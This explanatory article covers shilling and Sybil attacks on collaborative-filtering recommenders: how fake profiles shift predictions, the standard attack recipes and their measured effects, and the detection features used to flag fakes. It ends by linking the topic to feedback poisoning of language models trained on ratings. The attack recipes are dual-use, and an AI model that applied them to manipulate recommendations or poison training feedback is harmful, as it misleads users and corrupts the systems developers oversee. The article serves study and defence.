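# Shilling attacks and Sybil detection in recommender systems, and what they teach about feedback on language models

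## What are shilling and Sybil attacks?

A recommender system is software that suggests items such as films, books, music or news articles. Many rely on *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what one user will like from the ratings or behaviour of other users. A *shilling attack* adds fake accounts with false ratings to such a system to change what it recommends to everyone else. A *Sybil attack* is more general. One party poses as many, and the target can be anything that counts participants, such as an online poll or a network of computers that keep copies of one another's files. Most shilling attacks are also Sybil attacks, but the ones that aren't call for different defences.

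In most computer systems, a stranger has to break in to change how the system behaves. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues pointed out in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (2005) that recommenders are different, because the public is supposed to change their behaviour. An attacker can therefore manipulate one by opening accounts and rating things, without stealing a password or exploiting a software bug.

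### How a recommender predicts a rating

*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described an early collaborative filter for Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates web forums. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the system predicted their scores for articles they had not yet opened, based on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. The paper treated this task as filling in the blank cells of a table.

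This table comes from *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems*, the lecture slides for a textbook chapter. Each row is one *profile*, all the ratings from one account. Alice has not rated the last item, and the system has to predict whether she would like it.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Target item | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
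| User 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.54 |
| User 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.68 |
| User 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.72 |
| User 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Fake profile | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.87 |

A *user-based* recommender finds the users whose ratings are most similar to Alice's (her *neighbours*) and predicts her rating of the target item from theirs. The right-hand column shows each user's similarity to Alice, measured by the Pearson correlation over the items both have rated. It runs from +1, where two people's ratings rise and fall together, through 0, where they have no relation, to −1, where one likes what the other dislikes. Leaving aside the bottom row for now, User 2 is the most similar to Alice, while Users 1 and 3 have more or less the opposite taste.

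Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005), give the standard formula for turning neighbours into a prediction. For a user u and an item i:

prediction(u, i) = mean(u) + Σ [ sim(u, v) × (rating(v, i) − mean(v)) ] ÷ Σ |sim(u, v)|

Both sums run over the neighbours v who have rated item i, mean(u) is user u's average rating, and sim(u, v) is the similarity between users u and v. The prediction starts from the user's own average and moves up or down according to how far each neighbour's rating of the item lies from that neighbour's average, with more weight on more similar neighbours. The formula uses these deviations rather than the raw ratings because people use the scale differently. If one reader only gives scores from 3 to 5 and another with identical taste only gives 1 to 3, a 5 from the first should count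 as a 3 for the second.

In the simplest case, User 2 is Alice's only neighbour. Alice's mean rating is 3.25. User 2's mean over the five ratings in the table is 3, and User 2 gave the target item a 2, one point below that mean. With a single neighbour, the similarity cancels out, so the predicted rating is 3.25 − 1 = 2.25. Alice would probably not enjoy the target item, so the system should not recommend it.

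The bottom row is an account opened by an attacker. Its first four ratings track Alice's better than any real user's do, and it gives the target item a 5. The account's mean rating is 4, so its rating of the target item is one point above its mean. Adding this account changes the prediction for Alice to 4.25, even though no existing user's ratings have changed.

A bigger neighbourhood gives limited protection. With two neighbours, User 2 and the fake profile pull the prediction in opposite directions, and it comes out at about 3.4. If the attacker then opens a second, identical account, the fakes take both places and the prediction returns to 4.25. Mobasher and colleagues used 20 neighbours in their experiments and discarded any with a similarity below 0.1.

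An *item-based* recommender compares columns instead of rows. It finds the items whose ratings across all users are most similar to the target item's, then averages Alice's own ratings of those items, giving more weight to the closer matches. If people who liked the target item also tended to like Item 3, then Alice's 4 for Item 3 counts in the target's favour. This makes attacks harder. As Burke and colleagues noted, an attacker can create whole user profiles but can only add to an item's profile. Each fake account supplies a complete row but adds at most one rating to any column, which still contains the ratings from real users.

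*Matrix factorization* predicts ratings without explicit neighbours, by learning a short list of numbers for every user and every item. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's list by the item's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until these predictions come close to the ratings already in the table, and the same calculation then fills the blank cells. The first number could, for example, represent the amount of violence in a film and a viewer's appetite for it, although the learned numbers rarely have such a clear meaning. Fake profiles affect the predictions because training fits the target item's numbers to every rating of that item, including the false ones.

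### What goes into a fake profile

The *target item* is the one whose standing in the recommendations the attacker wants to change. In a *push* attack, fake profiles give it the highest rating on the scale to raise it, and in a *nuke* attack they give it the lowest rating to lower it (*A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*, 2024). A competitor might instead want to spoil recommendations throughout the system until people stop trusting it, a possible aim that *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) mentions.

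A fake account that rated only the target item would have no effect on a user-based recommender. It would have no other items in common with Alice, so it could not correlate with her or become one of her neighbours. The attacker therefore also rates *filler items*, such as Items 1 to 4 in the table, to make the profile resemble those of real users. This resemblance gets the profile into neighbourhoods and makes the account harder to detect. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) emphasizes the second purpose. Some attacks also include *selected items*, which are chosen for a specific reason, such as bestsellers that many people have rated. The remaining items stay blank. Researchers also call the procedure *profile injection* or, more often in recent papers, *data poisoning*.

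A push and a nuke can differ only in the rating the attacker gives the target item, but they may not work equally well. Resnick and colleagues described one possible reason in 1994, though they weren't considering attacks. If the first few readers rate an article too highly, more people open it and their ratings correct the score. But when the early ratings are too low, people who would have liked the article may never open it, so the score stays too low.

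False ratings can also bias the ratings of honest users. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which users who saw manipulated predictions shifted their own ratings toward those predictions. It isn't clear whether these users changed their minds or only their answers. Either way, part of the false opinion is now recorded in real users' profiles, and removing the fake accounts won't remove it.

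### Where the two terms come from

In ordinary English, a shill is a seller's accomplice who poses as a satisfied customer. Lam and Riedl, whose research group at the University of Minnesota ran the film recommender MovieLens, applied the word to users, "human or agent", who join a recommender system to vouch falsely for an item.

The first concerns advertising, not a recommender system. In June 2001 Sony Pictures admitted that it had used fake quotes to promote its films. Lam and Riedl mention more than one non-existent critic, while ABC News' *Movie Notes* (2001) names one, David Manning. He supposedly worked for The Ridgefield Press, a small Connecticut weekly that had no film critic and did not know that Sony was using its name.

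Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders on at least two occasions, according to Lam and Riedl. One was probably in late 2002, when a sex manual appeared on the page for a spiritual guide by the televangelist Pat Robertson, in the list of items that the same customers had shopped for. Christianity Today's *Seeking not to offend, Bush's holiday season doesn't leave anyone out* attributed it to hackers having fun. Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!* explains that Amazon generated such lists automatically from what visitors looked at and bought. If it was a prank, the pranksters could have done it by browsing the two pages together, without rating anything.

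The last incident comes from eBay, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale. Some members bought good feedback from other members to improve their own reputations.

Research on the problem was already under way by then. In *Robust Collaborative Recommendation*, Burke, O'Mahony and Hurley (2011) say it has been an active topic since 2002. Others built on *Collaborative recommendation* (2004), in which O'Mahony, Hurley and colleagues formally analysed how vulnerable nearest-neighbour methods are, then injected fake users into a user-based system. They managed both to raise and to lower its predictions. Burke and colleagues credit them with the terms push and nuke, and Lam and Riedl extended their experiments to item-based recommenders and to lists of top recommendations.

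Resnick and colleagues, who designed the early recommender system GroupLens, argued that readers have a reason to rate truthfully, because dishonest ratings later give them poor predictions. That reason doesn't apply to a shill, who doesn't want predictions and can abandon the account afterwards. GroupLens also let people rate under pseudonyms to protect their privacy. The system could link ratings made under the same pseudonym, but a pseudonym alone doesn't reveal whether its owner has another.

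Douceur named this second problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), although he was writing about peer-to-peer networks, not ratings. Such networks store data on several machines so that a single hostile machine cannot destroy it, which works only if the machines are really separate. Douceur therefore distinguished an *entity*, the actual party, from an *identity*, the label under which it appears. An entity that presents many identities can end up holding every copy of the data. He called this a Sybil attack, at Brian Zill's suggestion, after *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. He also argued that large systems can't realistically rule out the attack without a central authority to vouch for identities.

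The idea applies quite directly to ratings because collaborative filtering also depends on many separate sources. In this setting, a *Sybil identity* is one of many accounts that a single party controls and passes off as separate people.

### One party with many accounts, or many people

Lam and Riedl use "shill" without specifying how many people control the accounts. In the eBay case, each member who sold good feedback could have been a real person with one ordinary account, which would be shilling without any Sybil identities.

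This difference determines how much an identity check can help. If a site ties every account to a phone number, a payment card or a passport, opening five hundred accounts costs one attacker much more, perhaps too much. But the check doesn't stop an attacker from paying five hundred people to give the same product five stars, or a fan club from agreeing to do so in a group chat, because each person is who they claim to be. *Coordinated raters* are accounts that follow a common plan when they rate, whether one party runs them all or several people act together.

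A detector could look for both attacks in behaviour, such as accounts that rate the same items the same way in the same week. But five hundred people who love the same film may produce a similar pattern without coordinating. An identity check would not mistake them for a campaign, though it would also miss five hundred real people who were paid for their ratings.

### When the rated thing is a language model's answer

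Developers of language models also collect ratings. A chat service may put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response, or show two responses and ask which is better (*pairwise* feedback). Developers also pay people to make such comparisons. They can use all this feedback to train a *reward model*, a separate model that scores responses, ideally giving higher scores to those raters would like more. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Training a model to produce the responses that raters prefer is called *preference tuning*. Some versions learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The counterpart of a shilling attack is *feedback poisoning*, which means giving false ratings of a model's outputs to change how the model behaves after training. Researchers have tried this in experiments.

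Recommender systems and language models tuned on feedback both learn from strangers' opinions, but they differ in ways that may affect whether the same defences work. In the example with Alice, the recommender used many people's ratings of a fixed list of items to make a prediction for Alice alone. A language model's response is often a new text that only one person will ever rate, and preference tuning typically changes the model for all its users. Researchers have spent more than twenty years learning to find fake profiles, build recommenders that tolerate the ones they miss, and limit what extra accounts can achieve. How much of that work can developers reuse when people are rating a model's output?

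## How do fake profiles change recommendations, and how many does it take?

In a user-based recommender, a fake profile works by becoming one of the neighbours whose ratings feed the prediction. Take a user whose mean rating is 3 and who has two real neighbours, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. Both rated the target film one point below their own mean, so the system predicts

3 + [0.5 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1)] ÷ (0.5 + 0.4) = 2

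An attacker now adds three fake profiles. Each has a similarity of 0.6 to this user and rates the target 1.4 points above its own mean. The prediction becomes

3 + [−0.9 + 3 × 0.6 × 1.4] ÷ (0.9 + 1.8) = 3.6

The value of 1.4 is realistic. Ratings on MovieLens average about 3.6 out of 5, so a profile that imitates this average and gives the target a 5 rates it 1.4 points above the profile's mean.

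The first fake causes most of the change and would raise the prediction to 2.96 by itself. The second raises it to 3.37 and the third to 3.6. More copies can never raise it above 4.4, the user's mean plus 1.4, because the prediction is a weighted average and the fakes already have most of the weight. Similarity matters as much as the number of fakes. Three fakes with a similarity of 0.2 would have the same effect as one with 0.6, so an attacker has good reason to choose the filler ratings carefully.

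### Measuring an attack

The change from 2 to 3.6 is a *prediction shift* of 1.6. Researchers subtract the prediction before the attack from the prediction after it for every pair of test user and target item, then average the differences.

A large shift doesn't guarantee that anyone sees the item. A film whose predicted rating rises from 2 to 3.6 still ranks below every film predicted at 4. Mobasher and colleagues therefore also report the *hit ratio*, the share of test users whose top N recommendations include the target item. The choice of N matters because people rarely read far down a list. When Lam and Riedl examined 137,991 recommendation searches on MovieLens, the median search ended within the first 40 films.

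### The standard attacks

The standard attacks differ in which filler and selected items the fake profiles rate and how they rate them. The table shows the push version of each attack on a five-point scale, except for love/hate, which is mainly a nuke attack.

| Attack | Ratings besides the target's | What the attacker must know | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random items, with ratings scattered around the average for the whole system | The overall average | Moderately on user-based, very little on item-based |
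| Average | Random items, each with a rating near that item's own average | The average rating of each filler item | Strongly on user-based, weakly on item-based |
| Bandwagon | 5 for a few bestsellers, random ratings for the fillers | Which items are popular | Almost as well as the average attack on user-based, weakly on item-based |
| Segment | 5 for items that one group of users likes, 1 for the fillers | What that group likes | On both, mostly within the group |
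| Love/hate | 5 for random items, 1 for the target | Nothing about the ratings | On user-based, as the prediction formula suggests |

The average attack needs more information than the random attack, but that information is often public. Lam and Riedl point out that MovieLens itself showed each film's average rating, as did the Internet Movie Database. Mobasher and colleagues found that an attacker targeting a user-based recommender doesn't need all of it, because an average attack with a small set of filler items could do as well as one that rated everything.

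The bandwagon attack doesn't require knowing items' average ratings. A few bestsellers receive a large share of all ratings, so a fake profile that rates them shares items with almost every user. Anyone can identify the bestsellers without seeing the recommender's data.

Sundar, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Shilling Attacks and Their Detection Traits*, describe the crude love/hate attack as highly effective for nuking an item. This is probably because the prediction formula uses the distance between a rating and its profile's mean. If a profile gives 50 films a 5 and the target a 1, its mean is about 4.92, so the target's rating lies 3.92 points below it. In a nuke profile with an ordinary mean of 3.6, a rating of 1 lies only 2.6 points below. The reverse attack also works as a push, though less well.

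The evidence conflicts on how many items each fake profile should rate. Sundar and colleagues ran random attacks on a MovieLens data set with 943 users and 1,682 films. The target film averaged 1.9 across 31 ratings and appeared in nobody's top 40. It reached more users as the number of fake profiles rose from 1% to 7% of the real ones, but fewer when they held that number at 3% and added more filler ratings to each profile. They think the extra random ratings made the profiles less like those of real users. But Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues say in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that a random attack usually has to rate every item to be effective. The results may differ because of details in the algorithm. Some recommenders reduce the similarity between two users who have rated only a few of the same items, so a short fake profile has little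 influence.

Longer profiles also take more work to create. Mobasher and colleagues distinguish the effort of learning about the system from the effort of entering the ratings, and note that a site can increase the second by limiting how fast an account may rate. A few short profiles are therefore more practical than many long ones, and harder to notice. Attackers can disguise them further by adding noise, which usually makes the attack only slightly less effective.

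### Lam and Riedl's experiments

Lam and Riedl tested random and average attacks on a much larger set of MovieLens data, with 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They added 25, 50 or 100 bots, equal to between 0.3% and 1.3% of the number of real users. Each bot rated every film. In the random attack, the bots drew their ratings from a bell curve with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1. In the average attack, they centred the curve on each film's average rating.

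Each bot pushed or nuked all 22 target films at once. The targets had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and included obscure films, new releases and old favourites. The 24 experiments covered every combination of two algorithms, two kinds of bot, two aims and three attack sizes.

Besides prediction shift, Lam and Riedl measured the expected number of target films in a user's top 40. Ties count as fractions, so if three films tie for the last two places and one is a target, that film adds two-thirds. Before any attack, the average list held 0.57 target films under the user-based method and 0.24 under the item-based one. A random selection of 40 films would contain about 0.26 of the 22 target films. Because the starting numbers are low, even a small increase is a large percentage. The table below therefore converts Lam and Riedl's percentages for the push attacks back into films.

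| Push attack | User-based: prediction shift | User-based: targets in top 40 | Item-based: prediction shift | Item-based: targets in top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.57 | – | 0.24 |
| 25 random bots | 0.50 | 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 100 random bots | 0.83 | 10.0 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| 25 average bots | 1.03 | 7.9 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| 100 average bots | 1.30 | 11.5 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

With 100 average bots, the typical user-based list included more than half of the 22 targets, and they filled over a quarter of its places. Using 25 bots produced about four-fifths of the prediction shift that 100 did, which fits the diminishing returns in the worked example.

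The item-based method resisted much better, and Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer it. Its results also show that prediction shift can be a misleading measure of how much an attack changes recommendation lists. The 100 random bots moved the predictions by only 0.07 points but more than tripled the number of targets in the lists. Average bots moved the predictions much further but changed the lists less, and 100 of them were less effective at this than 25. When 100 random bots tried to lower the targets in a nuke attack, the targets instead appeared in item-based lists more than four times as often as before. Lam and Riedl couldn't explain this, although in small examples they found that pushing an item for some users could lower it for others.

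Nuke attacks with 100 average bots cut the number of targets in the lists by 75% under the user-based method and by 71% under the item-based one. But they shifted user-based predictions by 0.96 points, compared with 1.30 for the push. Lam and Riedl suggest that pushing may be easier on MovieLens because the average rating is above the midpoint of the scale. A high average would help a prediction reach 5, but it also leaves more room to fall, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference in shift.

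One of the paper's internal reviewers suspected that 20 neighbours were too few, since a few fake profiles could displace the real ones. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 neighbours. The results barely changed, and overall the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack.

### Why overall accuracy hides the attack

Operators commonly check a recommender by hiding some real ratings, predicting them, and averaging the size of the errors to get the *mean absolute error*. This error rose by no more than 0.023 points in any of the 24 experiments, even when the predictions for the targets moved by more than a full point.

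This is mostly because the 22 targets had about 10,000 ratings in total, or 1% of the data. If the predictions for that 1% are wrong by an extra 1.3 points and nothing else changes, the mean error rises by only about 0.013 points.

Lam and Riedl, however, judged the evidence insufficient to say whether the measure could reveal an attack. Researchers sometimes treat differences of this size as significant when they compare two algorithms, so an operator who saw a sudden jump might become suspicious. These bots would also have been easy to catch by other means, because each had rated 3,404 films while the average user had rated about 134. The experiments tested a crude attack whose accounts nobody removed, so they don't show how much damage a careful attacker could do without being noticed.

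### Why items with few ratings are easier to move

A user-based recommender can only use neighbours who have rated the target film. If it looks for 20 neighbours and only seven real users have rated the film, 25 bots that resemble the user can fill at least 13 of the 20 places. For a film with 2,654 ratings, the bots have to be more similar to the user than the best matches among the real raters.

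Researchers usually give attack size as a percentage of all users, which can make an attack look smaller than it is. Those 25 bots were only 0.3% of the users in Lam and Riedl's data, but if they all rated a film that had seven ratings, they would make up 78% of the accounts that had rated it.

The experiments partly support this reasoning. When 100 average bots pushed the target films in the user-based system, less popular films were easier to push, and popularity explained about 87% of the variation in how much more often a film appeared in the top 40. But popularity did not predict the effect on item-based lists or how far a film's predicted ratings moved. The film's average rating was a better guide to that movement.

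New films are a tempting target because they start with few ratings and their sellers have the most to gain. Lam and Riedl began the study partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new releases. They looked hard for signs of this in MovieLens and found none, but still suggested that operators protect new items by starting them off with ratings from critics or trusted volunteers.

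### The segment attack

The item-based method did well against random and average attacks, which were more effective against the user-based method. It predicts a rating from items similar to the target, and random or average ratings do little to change which items are similar. Mobasher and colleagues at DePaul University designed the segment attack to change those similarities.

Their item-based recommender measured the similarity of two items i and j with the *adjusted cosine*:

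sim(i, j) = Σ [ (rating(u, i) − mean(u)) × (rating(u, j) − mean(u)) ] ÷ [ √Σ (rating(u, i) − mean(u))² × √Σ (rating(u, j) − mean(u))² ]

The sums run over users u. Two items become more similar whenever a user rates both above, or both below, that user's own mean.

Suppose an attacker wants to promote a new film to horror fans. Each fake profile gives a 5 to the target and to three well-known horror films, and a 1 to sixteen other films. The profile's mean is 1.8, so the target and the horror films are each 3.2 points above it. For the target and any one of the horror films, this adds 3.2 × 3.2 = 10.24 to the numerator of the formula. For the target and any one of the other films, it adds 3.2 × (−0.8) = −2.56, which lowers their similarity. An average-attack profile with a mean of 3.6, a 5 for the target and a 4 for a well-liked film adds only 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56 for that pair.

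Once the horror films are the target's closest matches, the recommender predicts each person's rating of the target from their ratings of the horror films. It predicts a rating near 5 for someone who gave those films 5s and near 2 for someone who gave them 2s. The attacker doesn't need to know who the horror fans are, because the recommender identifies them from their ratings.

The idea came from an earlier attack that Burke and colleagues aimed at a single user, called Alice in their small invented example. They added five fake profiles to seven genuine ones, and the fake profiles gave similar ratings to the target item and Alice's favourite items. This raised the similarity between the target item and her top favourite from −0.78 to 0.77. The attacker had to know what Alice liked. Horror fans' tastes are much easier to guess, since lists of popular horror films are public.

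Mobasher and colleagues tested the segment attack on the MovieLens data set with 943 users. They defined horror fans as people who had given a 4 or 5 to at least three of *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*, and they averaged the results over 50 target films. Williams and colleagues, from the same group, report that an attack of 1%, about ten fake profiles, raised item-based predictions for the horror fans by 0.6 points, which would take a film from the average of 3.6 to 4.2. The effect across all users was unremarkable, so an operator who looked only at the overall average could miss the attack.

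The hit ratio showed the same contrast. Average and bandwagon attacks on the item-based system put the target in the top 50 for no more than about 3% of users. The segment attack did far better among horror fans, even at an attack size of 1%. Mobasher and colleagues then widened the definition of a horror fan to anyone who had liked any two of the five films, or only one. The effect weakened as the definition widened, but it was still strong with two films. The attack had similar results on fans of Harrison Ford's films.

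The segment attack also worked on user-based systems. Williams and colleagues found that it moved predictions for horror fans even further in those systems than in item-based ones, though a method that first sorted users into overlapping groups was more resistant. The DePaul group's longer study, *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), concluded that the standard user-based and item-based methods are both highly vulnerable to specific attacks. But it also found that "item-based proved far more robust overall", as quoted in Greg Linden's *Attacking recommender systems* (2007). An operator would still have reason to pick item-based, but couldn't rely on that choice alone as a defence.

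Linden argued that personalization makes this kind of spam less rewarding. If an attacker gets an item onto a site's list of most popular articles, everyone sees it, whereas a manipulated recommender shows it only to users whose neighbourhoods the fakes have entered. This argument is fair for an attacker who wants the largest possible audience, but weaker for a segment attack, because someone selling a horror film loses little if people uninterested in horror never see it.

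Matrix factorization, which doesn't look up neighbours, is also vulnerable. Shams and Leith (2023) found that an attacker could promote an item to a chosen cluster of users with little effort. As with neighbour-based methods, some items were easier to promote than others.

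## Which features separate a fake profile from a real user?

A detector converts each account's ratings into a few numbers, called *features* or *attributes*, and uses them to classify the account as genuine or fake.

Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, explains why raw ratings are a poor basis for detecting fake profiles. Most cells in a ratings table are blank, and a detector trained on them would need examples of every kind of attack on every possible target. But a feature such as how far a user's ratings are from everyone else's has the same meaning whichever film the attacker promotes.

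### Disagreement about rarely rated items

The best-known feature is *rating deviation from mean agreement* (RDMA), which Chirita and colleagues introduced in 2005. For a user u who has rated n(u) items, it is

RDMA(u) = Σ [ |rating(u, i) − mean(i)| ÷ count(i) ] ÷ n(u)

The sum runs over the items the user has rated, mean(i) is the average rating of item i, and count(i) is the number of ratings it has. RDMA is therefore the user's average disagreement with other people, weighted towards items with few ratings. These are also the items a small attack can move most easily in a user-based system.

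Take an honest user whose three ratings differ from the items' averages by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, where the items have 100, 200 and 50 ratings:

(0.5/100 + 1/200 + 0.5/50) ÷ 3 = 0.0067

A fake profile rates two filler items, each with 200 ratings, and stays within 0.2 of their averages. It then rates a target that has only 10 ratings 2.5 points above its average:

(0.2/200 + 0.2/200 + 2.5/10) ÷ 3 = 0.084

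The fake profile scores more than twelve times as high as the honest user, almost entirely because of the target item. But if the target item has 1,000 ratings, the fake profile's score drops to 0.0015, well below the honest user's.

Williams and his DePaul colleagues added two variants. *Weighted degree of agreement* (WDA) is the RDMA sum without the division by n(u). *Weighted deviation from mean agreement* (WDMA) keeps that division but divides each deviation by the square of the item's rating count, so rarely rated items get even more weight. This table applies all three measures to the same example and to a fake profile with 50 fillers instead of two.

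| Profile | RDMA | WDA | WDMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 0.0067 | 0.020 | 0.000092 |
| Fake, 2 fillers, target has 10 ratings | 0.084 | 0.252 | 0.0083 |
| Fake, 50 fillers, target has 10 ratings | 0.0059 | 0.300 | 0.00050 |
| Fake, 2 fillers, target has 1,000 ratings | 0.0015 | 0.0045 | 0.0000042 |

With 50 well-chosen fillers, the average includes so many unremarkable ratings that the fake's RDMA falls below the honest user's. The fake's WDMA is still about five times the honest user's. The gap in WDA is even larger, but only because WDA grows with the length of the profile. An honest user with the same habits and 51 ratings would have a WDA of 0.34, slightly higher than the fake's.

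These fillers all had 200 ratings, which makes the fake profile harder to detect. The standard attacks choose fillers at random, and most items in a catalogue have few ratings. Williams picked 50 target films at random from MovieLens, and 33 had 50 ratings or fewer. Random fillers would include a similar proportion of obscure films, whereas real users mostly rate popular ones. The three features can therefore expose a fake profile through its fillers as well as its target, unless the attacker chooses popular films as fillers.

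### Similarity and length

Chirita and colleagues also proposed *degree of similarity with top neighbours* (DegSim). To calculate it, a detector finds the k users most similar to an account and averages those similarities:

DegSim(u) = Σ sim(u, v) ÷ k

The sum runs over the k nearest neighbours v. Fake profiles are expected to resemble their closest neighbours more than real users resemble theirs, often because those neighbours are other fakes generated by the same method.

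The original value of k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was 25, but Williams found that no single version worked for every attack, so he used two. One had k = 450, about half of the profiles in his data. Long profiles full of random ratings agree with hardly anyone, so their average similarity to that many users is unusually low. The other had k = 2 and reduced the similarity of two accounts if they had rated fewer than 963 of the same films. The two nearest neighbours of a long average-attack profile are probably fakes too, so its similarity to them is unusually high. Williams chose these values by testing them on MovieLens and expected that other data would require different ones.

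*Length variance* (LengthVar) compares the number of ratings in a profile with the average:

LengthVar(u) = |n(u) − average n| ÷ Σ (n(v) − average n)²

The denominator sums over all users v, so it is the same for everyone, and only a user's distance from the average changes the score. This measure would easily expose Lam and Riedl's bots, which rated every film.

### Features built for particular attacks

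None of these features depends on a specific attack, and Williams reports that they couldn't reliably distinguish fake profiles from those of real people with odd tastes, especially when the profiles were short. The DePaul group therefore added features computed by guessing which item is the target and then testing whether the rest of the profile fits a known attack.

For the average attack, whose fillers lie close to each item's average, the test is *filler mean variance* (MeanVar):

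MeanVar(t, u) = Σ (rating(u, i) − mean(i))² ÷ (n(u) − 1)

Here t is the suspected target, and the sum covers every other item the user has rated. To find a push attack, the detector tries each item the user gave the highest possible rating as t and keeps the one that gives the lowest variance. In the example above, the fake profile with two fillers has a MeanVar of (0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.04. If the honest user gave the top rating to the item with a deviation of 1, that user's MeanVar is (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.25. The low value is suspicious because real people usually disagree with the average rating on some items.

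A weakness of random attacks is that their filler ratings are set without regard to which films people like, so they barely correlate with the films' average ratings. *Filler average correlation* measures how closely the two match.

The segment attack needs a wide gap between the ratings of the items it promotes and those of the fillers. *Filler mean target difference* (FMTD) measures this gap as the absolute difference between the average rating of a user's highest-rated items and the average rating of the rest. The detector then subtracts the average gap across all users. In the horror profile from the previous section, the gap is 5 − 1 = 4, the largest possible on a five-point scale. For Alice, who gave ratings of 5, 3, 4 and 1, it is 5 − 2.67 = 2.33. The same feature works on a love/hate attack if the detector uses the lowest-rated items instead of the highest-rated ones.

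The last addition, *target model focus* (TMF), compares accounts with one another. After the other features have identified suspected targets in every profile, TMF measures what share of those targets are the same item. For example, it might be unusual for fifty accounts to have the same obscure film as their suspected target, even though it is not unusual for one person to love that film.

### Which features carried the result

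Williams measured the value of each feature by its *information gain*, the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. If a share p of the profiles is fake, the uncertainty at the start is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The test had one fake profile for every 20 real users, so p is about 0.047 and the uncertainty is 0.276 bits. A perfect feature would therefore score 0.276 and a useless one 0. The table shows averages over 50 target films and eight filler sizes, from 3% to 100% of all films. Results for the bandwagon attack were very close to those for the random attack.

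| Feature | Random push | Average push | Segment push | Love/hate nuke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LengthVar | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.267 |
| WDMA | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| RDMA | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.239 | 0.249 |
| WDA | 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.246 | 0.253 |
| TMF | 0.194 | 0.185 | 0.176 | 0.267 |
| DegSim, k = 450 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.180 | 0.155 |
| DegSim, k = 2 | 0.103 | 0.177 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
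| FMTD | 0.130 | 0.189 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| Filler average correlation | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.190 | 0.094 |
| MeanVar | 0.099 | 0.093 | 0.222 | 0.200 |

FMTD separated segment and love/hate profiles from real ones almost perfectly, but the other specialized features did worse. MeanVar was designed for the average attack, yet it ranked twelfth by information gain among the thirteen features that Williams tested against that attack. Part of the reason is that these features need long profiles, in which unusual patterns are easier to detect. Information gain was also measured for each feature alone, and features can be more useful in combination.

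The score for profile length is probably inflated. Williams attributes it to few real users rating more than a small percentage of the films. That explains why the longer fake profiles stand out, but at a filler size of 3% or 5% a fake has only about 50 or 84 ratings, fewer than the average of 106 for real users in this data. Even if length separated fake from real profiles perfectly at the five largest filler sizes, its score would still have to average about 0.25 at the three smallest to reach 0.267 overall. Most likely, all the fake profiles in a given test had exactly the same number of ratings, so a narrow range of lengths was enough to identify them. An attacker could remove that clue by varying the number.

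RDMA and its two variants are more convincing. They scored at least 0.229 against every attack in the table, and slightly changing the length of each profile wouldn't affect them much. Williams calls WDMA the most informative feature he studied, although in his results it ranks below length against every attack and eighth against the segment attack.

### What the classifier caught

A *supervised* classifier learns from examples already labelled as real or fake. Williams built one from 15 features, using the smaller of the two MovieLens data sets from the previous section. He assumed that all the original users were genuine, split the ratings into two halves, and added fake profiles to each. The training half contained 19 attacks with different recipes and filler sizes, and fakes made up 10.5% of its profiles. To make the segment attack test harder, he trained the classifier on fake profiles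 aimed at Harrison Ford fans and tested it on fake profiles aimed at horror fans.

*Recall* is the share of fake profiles that a detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest users it flags. At an attack size of 1%, or nine fake profiles, the classifier easily found random and bandwagon attacks even when the profiles were short. Recall was lower for average and segment attacks with short profiles, and rose as the profiles got longer. With no attack present, the false positive rate was almost 3%.

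Larger attacks were harder to detect for some attack types and easier for others. For the random, average and bandwagon pushes, recall was highest for small attacks and slowly declined as attacks grew, probably because the fake ratings began to change what counted as normal. Segment profiles were very hard to find at an attack size of 0.5% but became easier to find as their number grew, because they are so alike that each new one raises the others' similarity to their nearest neighbours. Love/hate attacks followed the same pattern as segment attacks, mainly because TMF becomes more informative when many profiles share a target.

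The classifier missed small segment attacks even though FMTD alone could separate segment profiles well. Part of the reason is probably that information gain is calculated using the correct labels for the attack in question, so the dividing line is the one that suits that attack best, whereas the classifier had to apply lines learned from a mixture of other attacks. This is a reason not to read the information gain table as a forecast of recall.

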